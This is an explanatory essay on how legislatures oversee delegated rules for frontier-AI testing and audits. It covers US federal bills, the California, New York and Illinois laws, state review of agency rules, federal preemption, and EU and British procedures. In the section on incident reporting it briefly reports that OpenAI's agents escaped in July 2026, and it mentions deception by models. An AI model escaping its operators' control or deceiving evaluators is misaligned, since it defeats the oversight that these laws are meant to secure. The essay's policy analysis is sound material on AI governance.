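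The separate clauses would affect the bargaining over renewal. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper expected the draft to displace several state laws on frontier developers. Companies that preferred a single federal law would want to renew the clause displacing state laws, and supporters of testing would want to renew the audits. If all the parts had to be renewed together, each side would have a reason to help the other. Because they are separate, a future Congress could keep blocking state laws after the federal duties had lapsed. It could also renew the IVO system but forget to renew CAISI, leaving nobody to issue licences.

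Expiry can also remove duties that were supposed to continue. Under the draft, developers and IVOs would have to keep audit reports for five years, but the section containing that duty would expire after three. The clause exempting the reports from the Freedom of Information Act would expire too, although other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, might still protect some of them. Fines for earlier violations would probably survive, because a general federal statute preserves liabilities incurred under a temporary law unless that law provides otherwise.

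The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no sunset, so its duties and its limits on state laws would continue until Congress changed them. Press accounts can give a different impression. Saxena, for instance, describes the draft's three-year limit on state laws while discussing the FRONTIER Act, and a reader could easily assume that the limit applies to the bill.

The bill does use short, well-designed expiry dates for emergency orders. When a provisional order lapses, the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. To renew a final order, the Secretary has to make a new finding based on current conditions. A restriction therefore ends unless it can still be justified, but Congress doesn't have to vote to keep it in force. A law could apply the same method to individual tests. Each test would expire after a year or two unless the agency published evidence that the test still measured a real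 danger, while the duty to test would be permanent.

### A drafting checklist

| Choice | What to write into the law | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| What to delegate | The goal, the scope and the consequence of a bad result, with tasks left to evaluators | The agency can change who passes by adjusting a "technical" setting |
| Who can change the scope | A named official, with published criteria and a role for Congress | Only Congress can act, and the definition is out of date within a year or two |
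| Direction of change | A power to raise or lower the threshold, with the stronger check on the riskier direction | The criteria call for a lower threshold but the official can only raise it |
| Silence from Congress | A stated default and, if the law requires approval, a fast track to a vote | A proposal with majority support dies in committee or in a filibuster |
| Silence from the agency | A clock that starts with a complete submission, and limits on release after a missed deadline | A shortage of evaluators lets an untested model reach the public |
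| Time for review | A waiting period at least as long as the procedure for stopping the measure | Congress reverses a change after companies have begun to rely on it |
| Deadlines for developers | A start date linked to the agency's preparations, plus a latest date | Developers have to hire auditors before any have licences, or the duty never starts |
| Waivers | A statement of who can waive a test and when Congress hears about it | An official exempts a company under a different law |
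| Sunset | An expiry date that follows several useful reports, with linked provisions ending together | The duties lapse during an unrelated dispute, or the office ends before its duties do |
| Cross-references | A final check that every reference leads to the intended clause | The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds refers to lettered subsections of section 2, which numbers its definitions |

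## Review by American state legislatures and federal preemption

Congress is still considering bills, but three states have passed frontier-AI laws. Governors signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. None of these laws prescribes a particular test. They leave the details to developers, auditors or agencies, and each legislature checks the results differently. Congress could preempt all three laws.

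### California

California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers choose their own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks, and the scores that count as dangerous. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, assesses its models against them and uses outside evaluators.

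The Legislature kept control of whom the law covers, because only a new statute can change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update those definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

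The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious incidents, has a narrow power to make regulations accepting a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting as a substitute for California's own requirements. A developer that chooses the substitute breaks California law if it doesn't follow the federal document, even if that document is otherwise voluntary. The office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal document stops meeting the state's conditions.

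California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. As in the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods. SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and their main incentive to do so is probably legal. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

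The California State Assembly's *SB 813* analysis describes an earlier version that would have created a commission on AI standards and safety. The final law has no commission, but it requires each IVO to send the Legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods. Legislators could learn from this summary about a change like the cut from 20 attempts to ten in the MT-7 example, unless the IVO redacted it as a trade secret. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent reporting requirement.

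The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors can sell audits covered by the law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can write regulations to carry out the law, but it can spend the registration fees only after the Legislature appropriates them. The requirements in the digest mostly concern auditors' independence and honesty, so a registered auditor could still use a poor test.

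### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the state's Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither California nor Illinois has given an agency comparable general power over developers. The department might be able to specify what a developer's risk assessment must include, depending on how the courts read its authority. Fees on developers pay for a new office within the department, which will publish a yearly report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

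Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. A developer that becomes large after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

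The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency requirements, and must assess the developer's internal controls. As in the FRONTIER Act's ordinary audits, the auditor doesn't judge whether the framework is strict enough.

The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where a professional body of accountants writes the standards for most private companies' audits. Those standards don't specify how many attempts a model should get at a practice network. The Act doesn't specify an edition of the standards, so what it requires can change without a vote in the General Assembly.

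The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the Act. From 2029 it must send the General Assembly a yearly report with anonymised information on incidents and any recommended changes to the law. The agency may also choose to pass on individual incident reports. It may have little to share about the audits, because the Act entitles it only to a redacted copy of each audit report.

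| Law | Who sets the testing or audit detail | What the legislature kept |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers, in their own frameworks | Control of the definitions, with yearly advice from officials |
| California SB 813 | IVOs propose methods and an agency sets criteria for designating them | Yearly reports from each IVO, and a report on the agency's working groups |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, under rules on independence | Control of spending from the registration fund |
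| New York RAISE Act | Developers, subject to rules from the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report, and the power to amend the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers write frameworks and auditors choose audit methods | Control of the definitions, with yearly reports from 2029 |

Illinois requires an audit but doesn't license auditors, so a developer could hire one of the IVOs that California will designate, even though California doesn't require developers to use them. However, California's deadline for writing the criteria for IVOs is the day the Illinois requirement takes effect, so the first Illinois audits may come too early to use one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that Virginia considered licensing IVOs but instead asked a legislative commission to study the idea.

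### How states review agency rules

Nearly every state has a procedure for legislators to review agency rules, but its legal force varies widely. In New York, a joint commission of legislators can study a proposed rule, hold hearings and send comments to the agency, but it can't block the rule. If the Department of Financial Services issued a weak rule on risk assessments, legislators could strengthen it only by persuading the department or passing a law, which the governor could veto.

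California assigns the main review of regulations to an executive body, the Office of Administrative Law, which can reject a regulation that is unclear, unnecessary or outside the agency's authority. A legislative committee can require the office to give an existing regulation priority review, but the office doesn't judge whether the policy is wise. A committee could therefore use this procedure against a confusing registration rule under AB 1405, but not against one it only thought too lenient.

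In other states, a small committee can stop a rule. Illinois's Joint Committee on Administrative Rules has 12 legislators, with equal numbers from each chamber and each party. It can object to a proposed rule by a simple majority, and the agency then has 90 days to respond. The agency can refuse to make changes and still adopt the rule, but if it doesn't respond, by law the proposal counts as withdrawn.

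The committee can also prohibit a proposed rule from taking effect. This requires eight votes, three-fifths of its members, so at least two must come from each party. The members must find that the rule is objectionable on one of the grounds in the state's Administrative Procedure Act and would seriously threaten "the public interest, safety, or welfare". The prohibition becomes permanent unless both chambers vote to lift it within 180 days.

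### An Illinois rule on AI auditors

Suppose the emergency management agency proposed that anyone auditing a frontier developer must already have run a cyberattack test on at least one frontier model. The dates below assume that it published the proposal on 5 March 2027 and moved to each stage as soon as the law allowed.

| Date | Step | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2027 | The agency publishes the proposal, and at least 45 days of public comment begin | Send questions or suggestions |
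| 19 April | The agency submits the rule to the committee for up to 45 days | Object by simple majority, or prohibit the rule with eight votes |
| 3 June | The review period ends, unless both sides agree to extend it by up to 45 days | If it hasn't acted, the agency can adopt the rule |
| 30 November | The General Assembly's 180 days end, if the committee issued a prohibition on 3 June | A prohibition that both chambers haven't lifted becomes permanent |

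The timing would favour the committee because the General Assembly usually finishes its regular session by 31 May. If the committee prohibited the rule in early June, supporters would probably have only a short autumn session in which to lift the prohibition. It would take eight members, not six, to block the rule permanently, and they could do so without a vote of either chamber or the governor's signature.

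The committee's most likely objection would be that the agency had no power to make the rule. SB 315 requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but its main sections don't give the agency a general power to make rules, so the agency would have to rely on whatever powers it holds under other laws. It would have clearer authority to make a rule on how its costs are divided into fees for developers, because SB 315 requires it to collect those fees.

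Some important decisions might never reach the committee. SB 315 directs the agency to list on its website any federal document that a developer can follow instead of the state's requirements. To qualify, the document must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, among other conditions. No current federal document requires such audits, but a future listing could replace most of a developer's duties under the Act. Illinois law generally treats an agency statement of general applicability as a rule, so legislators could argue that the agency should submit a listing to the committee. The agency could reply that the Act requires it only to post the list on its website.

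The committee depends on the executive's cooperation. In 2007, Governor Rod Blagojevich tried to expand a public health-insurance programme through an emergency rule. The committee suspended the rule, but he continued the expansion, treating the committee's decision as advice. When the Illinois House impeached him in January 2009, the charges included his defiance of the committee as well as his better-known alleged attempt to sell a U.S. Senate seat.

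### State courts and constitutions

*Chadha* interprets the U.S. Constitution, so it doesn't bind state courts considering their own legislatures' powers, but many have reached a similar result. Alaska's supreme court struck down a legislative veto in 1980, three years before *Chadha*, and courts in New Jersey, Kentucky and Kansas did the same over the next few years.

In 1992, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a joint legislative committee to suspend agency rules temporarily. Later laws let the committee delay a rule, object to it indefinitely or suspend it more than once. The committee used these powers to hold up a ban on conversion therapy by licensed counsellors and an update to the commercial building code. In July 2025, the court ruled 4 to 3 in *Evers v. Marklein* that the powers were unconstitutional and abandoned its 1992 approach. The majority used a test close to *Chadha*'s and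 held that changing people's legal rights in this way required a bill.

The building code is a useful precedent for AI tests because it was a detailed safety standard that experts had to update regularly. After the ruling, Wisconsin legislators who dislike such an update have to pass a bill to block it. The dissenters worried, like Justice White in *Chadha*, that elected legislators would have too little control over agencies. But a committee that can block a rule indefinitely lets a few legislators defeat a law that both chambers passed.

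The Illinois committee's power to prohibit rules comes from an ordinary statute, so it would be vulnerable to the Wisconsin court's reasoning. The Wisconsin ruling isn't binding in Illinois, and the Illinois Supreme Court doesn't appear to have decided the question. An organisation that wanted the rule on AI auditors could ask a court to decide the question.

A state whose courts reject the legislative veto can amend its constitution to allow one. New Jersey's supreme court struck down a general legislative veto in 1982, and voters approved an amendment ten years later. If the New Jersey Legislature finds that a rule is inconsistent with the intent of the underlying law, it can notify the agency, which has 30 days to amend or withdraw the rule. If the agency doesn't, a majority of all the members of each chamber can cancel the rule after a public hearing, without the governor's signature.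 Legislators who objected to an AI testing rule only because of its cost would have to explain why the cost made the rule inconsistent with the law's intent.

Unlike most courts, Idaho's supreme court upheld legislative rejection of rules in 1990, on the ground that a rule is not equal to a statute. Idaho voters narrowly refused to add this power to the state constitution in 2014, then approved it in 2016. Connecticut's constitution goes further by allowing a legislative committee to reject a regulation.

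### Requiring a vote on costly rules

Florida requires its Legislature to ratify any rule likely to have costs or certain adverse economic effects above $1 million over five years. Legislators enacted the requirement in 2010 over Governor Charlie Crist's veto. The threshold is low enough that a rule requiring an AI test would need a vote if the test cost three developers $100,000 each per year, or $1.5 million in total over five years. A similar Wisconsin law requires the Legislature to pass a bill approving any rule that would cost $10 million or more over any two years. The same AI rule would cost $600,000 over two years and need no vote there. *Evers v. Marklein* didn't concern this Wisconsin law.

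Legislatures can approve rules quickly when the public is paying attention. A dozen residents died after Hurricane Irma cut off the air conditioning at a Florida nursing home in September 2017. State agencies required nursing homes and assisted living facilities to install backup power, and the Legislature ratified the permanent rules in March 2018. But the Legislature's regular session lasts only 60 days. An agency that finishes a less prominent rule just after the session can wait most of a year for ratification, long enough for evaluators to replace an AI test several times.

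Idaho's rules expire every year unless the Legislature renews them. In spring 2019 the two chambers adjourned without agreeing on a renewal bill, leaving more than 8,000 pages of regulations due to lapse on 1 July. Governor Brad Little kept most of them in force as temporary rules and let others expire, so the legislators' dispute gave him more control over which rules survived.

Brian Gerber, Cherie Maestas and Nelson Dometrius surveyed heads of state agencies for a 2005 study and found that state legislatures had more influence over rulemaking where they could review rules before the rules took effect. In *The Politics of Regulatory Reform* (2013), Stuart Shapiro and Debra Borie-Holtz examined data from 28 states and found little sign that procedural controls reduced the amount of regulation. The two findings are compatible, since legislators might change the content of rules without changing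 their number.

Neither study isolates the effect of a requirement like Florida's, and that effect would be hard to measure. A count of the rules that the Legislature refused to ratify would miss rules that an agency never proposed, split into cheaper parts or weakened to stay below $1 million. A drop in the number of rules could also reflect a new governor's priorities.

### Preemption from 2025 to 2026

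A valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject even where there is no conflict. If Congress preempted SB 315's audit requirement, neither the Illinois committee nor the full General Assembly could restore it.

Congress came closest to a broad ban in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to deploy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated with Senator Cruz over a compromise, then led the effort to remove the moratorium, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates opposition to preemption itself, since Cruz and others kept trying to pass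 it, including through a failed attempt to attach it to that year's defence bill.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reported. The order couldn't preempt any state law by itself, because that power belongs to Congress. A state might still weaken a law to protect its funding or avoid a lawsuit, but after the order, Illinois passed SB 315 and California passed both of its laws on auditors.

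The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act revived preemption in a narrower form. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let them regulate how people use and deploy AI. The distinction is hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that a state law on chatbots might count as regulating development if a company had to retrain its model to comply.

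The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, replaced that distinction with a list of subjects. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting for frontier models. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and set conditions on the AI they buy. Illinois could therefore probably refuse to buy a model that hadn't passed an independent audit, even if it could no longer require the audit by law.

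### A ceiling or a floor

The revision that Trahan outlined on 19 November 2026 would turn section 9 into "floor preemption", under which federal duties would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. However, it is often hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. The table compares SB 315 with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Subject | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Which is more protective? |
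|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a yearly audit | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Depends on the company |
| Review of whether safeguards are adequate | None required | Required for very large developers | FRONTIER Act |
| Loss of control that a developer must report | Only if it causes death or injury | No death or injury needed | FRONTIER Act |
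| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation for each day | Illinois for a later one-day violation, FRONTIER Act for a long one |

A frontier developer with revenue of $600 million and AI spending of $700 million over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. A developer with revenue of $100 million and spending of $2 billion would need one under the federal bill but not in Illinois. If courts compared the laws duty by duty, the first company would still need its Illinois audit. If they compared each law as a whole, they might conclude that the federal bill was more protective and set aside the Illinois audit requirement. The revised text should specify which method applies.

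For incident reporting, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas California's law, like SB 315, covers it only if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, nobody was injured, as far as is known, so California's rule on loss of control probably didn't cover the escape. California separately covers some deception by models, except in evaluations designed to elicit it.

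A strict federal ceiling would also make it riskier for Congress to overturn a federal standard. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and later disapproved the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for risk frameworks, the ban on state obligations would remain, because it is in the Act rather than the rule. States couldn't set their own minimum requirements while the agency wrote new ones. Under a federal floor, stricter state requirements would still apply. Congress could achieve much the same with a ceiling by suspending preemption on any subject that has no federal standard in force.

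### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company trains and tests a model once, for the whole country. Ball argues in a draft statute that different state rules on training and evaluation fragment safety practice and burden start-ups. For example, if one state required 20 attempts at each cyberattack task and another required a different set of tasks, evaluators could spend time on duplicate tests instead of better ones. Federal agencies also have classified information about cyberattacks and weapons that state officials usually lack. A large state's law can in effect bind developers everywhere, although people in other states had no vote on it.

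The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures cover AI in general, so they are weak evidence about the cost of frontier testing rules.

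State laws on frontier models differ little so far. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and New York amended its law to align with California's. The most demanding duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. The argument that differing state laws justify federal preemption would be stronger if states began to require different tests.

Opponents of preemption argue that states have acted where Congress hasn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at a panel in December, Keith reported. Illinois is trying compulsory audits, California voluntary verification, and New York has given a regulator broad powers, so in a few years Congress could see which arrangement found problems that developers had missed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group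 Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

State experiments have limits when the risk is catastrophic, because one state's weak test could let through a model that harms people in all the others. Fiefia himself thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of matters such as children's safety and fraud. A federal minimum that allowed stricter state rules would address that concern better than banning state standards or leaving the subject to the states. Companies would still face some duplicate tests, which Congress could reduce by requiring states to accept a federal test that measures the same risk.

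Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and fellow panellist Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, didn't expect one in that time. If they are right, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect before any federal replacement, and large developers will have to start preparing for their first Illinois audits in 2027.

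## How parliaments outside the United States block delegated rules

In the European Union, Britain and Australia, a single legislative chamber can stop some rules by passing a resolution, without another chamber's agreement or a president's signature. *Chadha* denied Congress this kind of power. A chamber's ability to stop an AI test depends on the type of document that contains the test. The EU alone uses four types: delegated acts, implementing acts, codes of practice and harmonised standards.

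### Delegated acts and the EU's compute threshold

A delegated act lets the European Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of an EU law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use delegated acts to update the threshold for models with systemic risk, which providers must evaluate. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, shows that this number hadn't changed since 2024.

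The European Commission must raise or lower the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As with the American thresholds, technical progress could justify either change. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which are reasons to lower the threshold. But the Commission has explained that the threshold should keep singling out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission could also add further thresholds.

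The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the EU procedure for delegated acts. After consulting experts from the member states, the Commission adopts a delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act enters into force only if neither objects. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.

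If the European Commission notified Parliament and the Council on 1 March 2027 of an act raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, they would have until 1 June to object, or 1 September with an extension. The 10²⁵ threshold would apply in the meantime. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 votes if all 720 seats are filled. A vote of 340 to 290 against the act would therefore not block it, and absent members would in effect help the Commission. The Council would need at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, compared with the 15 governments needed to pass most laws. The act could therefore survive even if 19 governments opposed it.

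If either institution reached the majority it needs to object, the threshold would stay at 10²⁵. Neither can amend the delegated act, so a Parliament that preferred 3 × 10²⁵ would have to reject 10²⁶ and hope that the Commission adopted a new act with the lower figure. Article 97 has no equivalent of the American bar on reissuing a disapproved rule, so the Commission could adopt a similar act the following month.

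Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation at any time, by the same majorities. Delegated acts already in force would remain in force, but changing the threshold would then require a new EU law, which normally only the Commission can propose. Revocation therefore mainly helps legislators who want to keep the current threshold.

The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the end, or by about the end of April 2029. The Commission must report on the delegation nine months before it ends, so Parliament and the Council would have roughly six months to read the report and decide.

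The Commission can designate an individual model as having systemic risk without facing Parliament's veto, because a designation is a decision about one model rather than a delegated act. It can base the designation on criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users, even if training used less than 10²⁵ operations. If Parliament blocked a delegated act lowering the general threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the Commission could still designate models above that level one at a time, provided it could justify each choice.

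### How often Parliament and the Council object

The European Commission adopts more than a hundred delegated acts in most years, and the European Parliament and the Council usually object to a few at most. Many of the acts are technical, and some of these contain test methods.

In 2023, for example, the Commission adopted test procedures for systems that warn distracted drivers. Parliament had two months from 13 July to object, including its summer break. The minutes in the European Parliament's *Delegated acts (Rule 111(2))* (2023) record the referral to the responsible committee on 13 September, the day the two months ended. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected, and the procedures became law. The AI Act allows three months, but Parliament could still lose much of that time to the summer break if it were notified of an act in early July.

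In September 2016 the European Parliament voted 602 to 4 to reject rules on the information sheets that people receive before buying certain investments, partly because members thought a method of projecting returns could make risky products look safe. The European Commission revised the rules, and legislators postponed the underlying law by a year so that companies wouldn't have to comply with it without the revised rules. An objection to an AI test could leave a similar gap in the rules if the law's main duties depended on the test.

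In July 2019, the Council of the European Union blocked a technical standard for how vehicles communicate with each other and with roadside equipment, after 21 governments opposed it. Critics thought the standard favoured Wi-Fi over newer mobile technology. The European Parliament had declined to object to it a few months earlier.

A much closer vote concerned car emissions. After Volkswagen admitted cheating in laboratory tests, the EU introduced tests on real roads. For the first few years, the Commission's measure let new diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test. The Commission justified this partly by the uncertainty of portable measuring equipment. In February 2016 a motion to veto the measure failed by 323 votes to 317. The older procedure that applied also required a majority of all members, or 376 votes, so the motion was 59 votes short.

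Paris, Brussels and Madrid then went to court. In 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had in effect changed the emission limit, which only the legislators could do. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case. A tolerance in an AI test would raise the same question. If the legislators barred models that could carry out a cyberattack, and the Commission allowed five successes in 20 attempts, a court might have to decide whether that tolerance was a measurement detail or a change in the law.

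### Implementing acts and the rules for evaluating models

In an implementing act, the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying a law. National governments have more control over these acts than Parliament does, because a committee of their representatives, chaired by the Commission, votes on each draft. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98 Committee Procedure* shows that the AI Act refers to the EU's standard "examination" procedure for these votes.

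If a qualified majority of governments supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it. If a qualified majority opposes it, the Commission can't adopt it but can revise it or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt it. Exceptions include drafts that a simple majority opposes and drafts on protecting people's health or safety, which might include some AI tests.

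The European Parliament has no vote in the committee. Under its *Rule 115*, it can pass a resolution stating that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers or conflicts with EU law, and ask the Commission to withdraw or amend it. The Commission has to review the draft, but can then adopt it unchanged. Between 2014 and 2019 Parliament passed 36 resolutions against authorising genetically modified crops, and the Commission generally authorised them anyway. This shows that a resolution achieves little if the Commission is determined to proceed. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because governments were deadlocked on most of those crops and the Commission felt bound to decide.

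An implementing act sets the rules for how the AI Office evaluates frontier models. The Commission took public comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final version on 20 July with the member-state committee's support, and the act entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

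The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and inspect and change the system's state while using it. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would help keep test tasks secret.

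Outside experts can carry out evaluations for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission has to consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, staff or resources. A provider can object to an expert's appointment but can't veto it.

The access rules don't specify the cyberattack tasks, the number of attempts or the score that should cause concern. The AI Office can decide these for each evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the provider's information isn't enough. Neither the member-state committee nor Parliament votes on the individual tests. A national government could therefore support the regulation without knowing how demanding the evaluations would be.

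One clause could have given Parliament grounds for a resolution because it lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation rests on powers to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A member could argue that keeping a model off the market is more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission could answer that the AI Act already lets it ask providers to restrict or withdraw a model, so the clause only governs how it acts in an emergency. The Commission has the better case if it uses the clause briefly and in real emergencies. But a resolution wouldn't have bound the Commission, and now that the regulation is in force, a court challenge or new legislation would be the main way to remove the clause.

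### The code of practice

Parliament had an even smaller formal role in the code of practice for general-purpose models. Neither it nor the Council voted on the code. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, confirmed that the code was an adequate way for companies to show compliance.

Under Article 56 of the AI Act as passed in 2024 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), the Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the EU. It didn't do this in 2025. If it had, the member-state committee would have voted and Parliament could have passed a non-binding resolution. The less formal endorsement avoided both checks but left the code voluntary.

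*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a note from Parliament's research service, reported heated discussions about the code. In March 2025, several members who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission about the third draft. They objected mainly that it made the assessment of some risks optional, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that a code shouldn't narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed.

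The final code partly met this objection. Signatories must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other possible systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, and assess any they identify. A company therefore has more discretion over election interference than over cyberattacks. Members who dislike this can question the Commission or press it to revise the code, but they can't vote to reject it.

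The Commission could have set common rules by implementing act if the code had not been finished in time or the AI Office had found it inadequate, under a passage of the AI Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*. Parliament would then have had its usual non-binding right to object.

### Objections to harmonised standards

A harmonised standard gives companies a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has found it suitable and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

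Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, lets the European Parliament or any member state formally object to a standard. The objector has to explain in detail why the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission consults national representatives or experts, then decides whether to publish, withhold, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

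Germany used this procedure against a European standard for diggers and other earth-moving machines. The standard relied on an international test of how much the driver could see, and German officials argued that the test left dangerous blind spots around the machine. In January 2015 the Commission published the standard's reference with a restriction, so following the section on visibility no longer gave a presumption of compliance. Manufacturers could still use the rest of the standard, but had to show in another way that drivers could see well enough.

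The same procedure could work well on an AI standard with one weak test. Suppose a harmonised standard gave a model only three attempts at each cyberattack task. A government could argue that three attempts were too few to detect a dangerous ability, and the Commission could withdraw the presumption for that section alone. This is more precise than an objection to a delegated act, which rejects the whole act. Writing an objection to a standard takes technical expertise, though, which a national safety agency is more likely to have than a parliamentary committee.

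| Document | AI example | Who decides | What Parliament can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | A change to the 10²⁵ threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Block it with a majority of all members |
| Implementing act | Rules on access for evaluations | Commission, after a vote of the member-state committee | State that it exceeds the Commission's powers, without binding effect |
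| Code of practice | Risks that a signatory must assess | Independent experts draft it, and the Commission and AI Board assess it | Question and criticise |
| Harmonised standard | A method of testing accuracy | Standards bodies write it, and the Commission publishes the reference | Lodge a reasoned objection for the Commission to decide |

### Annulment and approval in Britain

British ministers make most delegated rules as statutory instruments, usually under the "negative" procedure. The minister signs the rule and lays it before Parliament, and it stands unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords annuls it, generally within 40 days. The motion to annul is called a "prayer". Under the "affirmative" procedure, a rule needs a vote of approval, normally from both Houses. Neither procedure usually lets members amend the rule.

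The negative procedure is weak mainly because the government controls most of the Commons' time. The opposition can propose an annulment, but the 40 days may run out before any debate. In April 2021, Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, had three such motions up for debate in the last week of the parliamentary session, according to the Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (2021). One of the debates took place in a committee, which can discuss a rule but not annul it.

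The Commons is last known to have annulled a rule in 1979, when it rejected an order on paraffin prices. A government normally has a Commons majority, so annulment requires some of its own members to rebel. The Lords has the same power over most instruments, and governments often lack a majority there. But its members are unelected and by convention rarely use the power. In 2000 they rejected rules for London's first mayoral election, in 2007 an order that would have given Manchester a large casino, and in 2012 a legal-aid order. When they voted in 2015 to delay cuts to tax credits, the government dropped the cuts but also commissioned a review of the Lords' powers.

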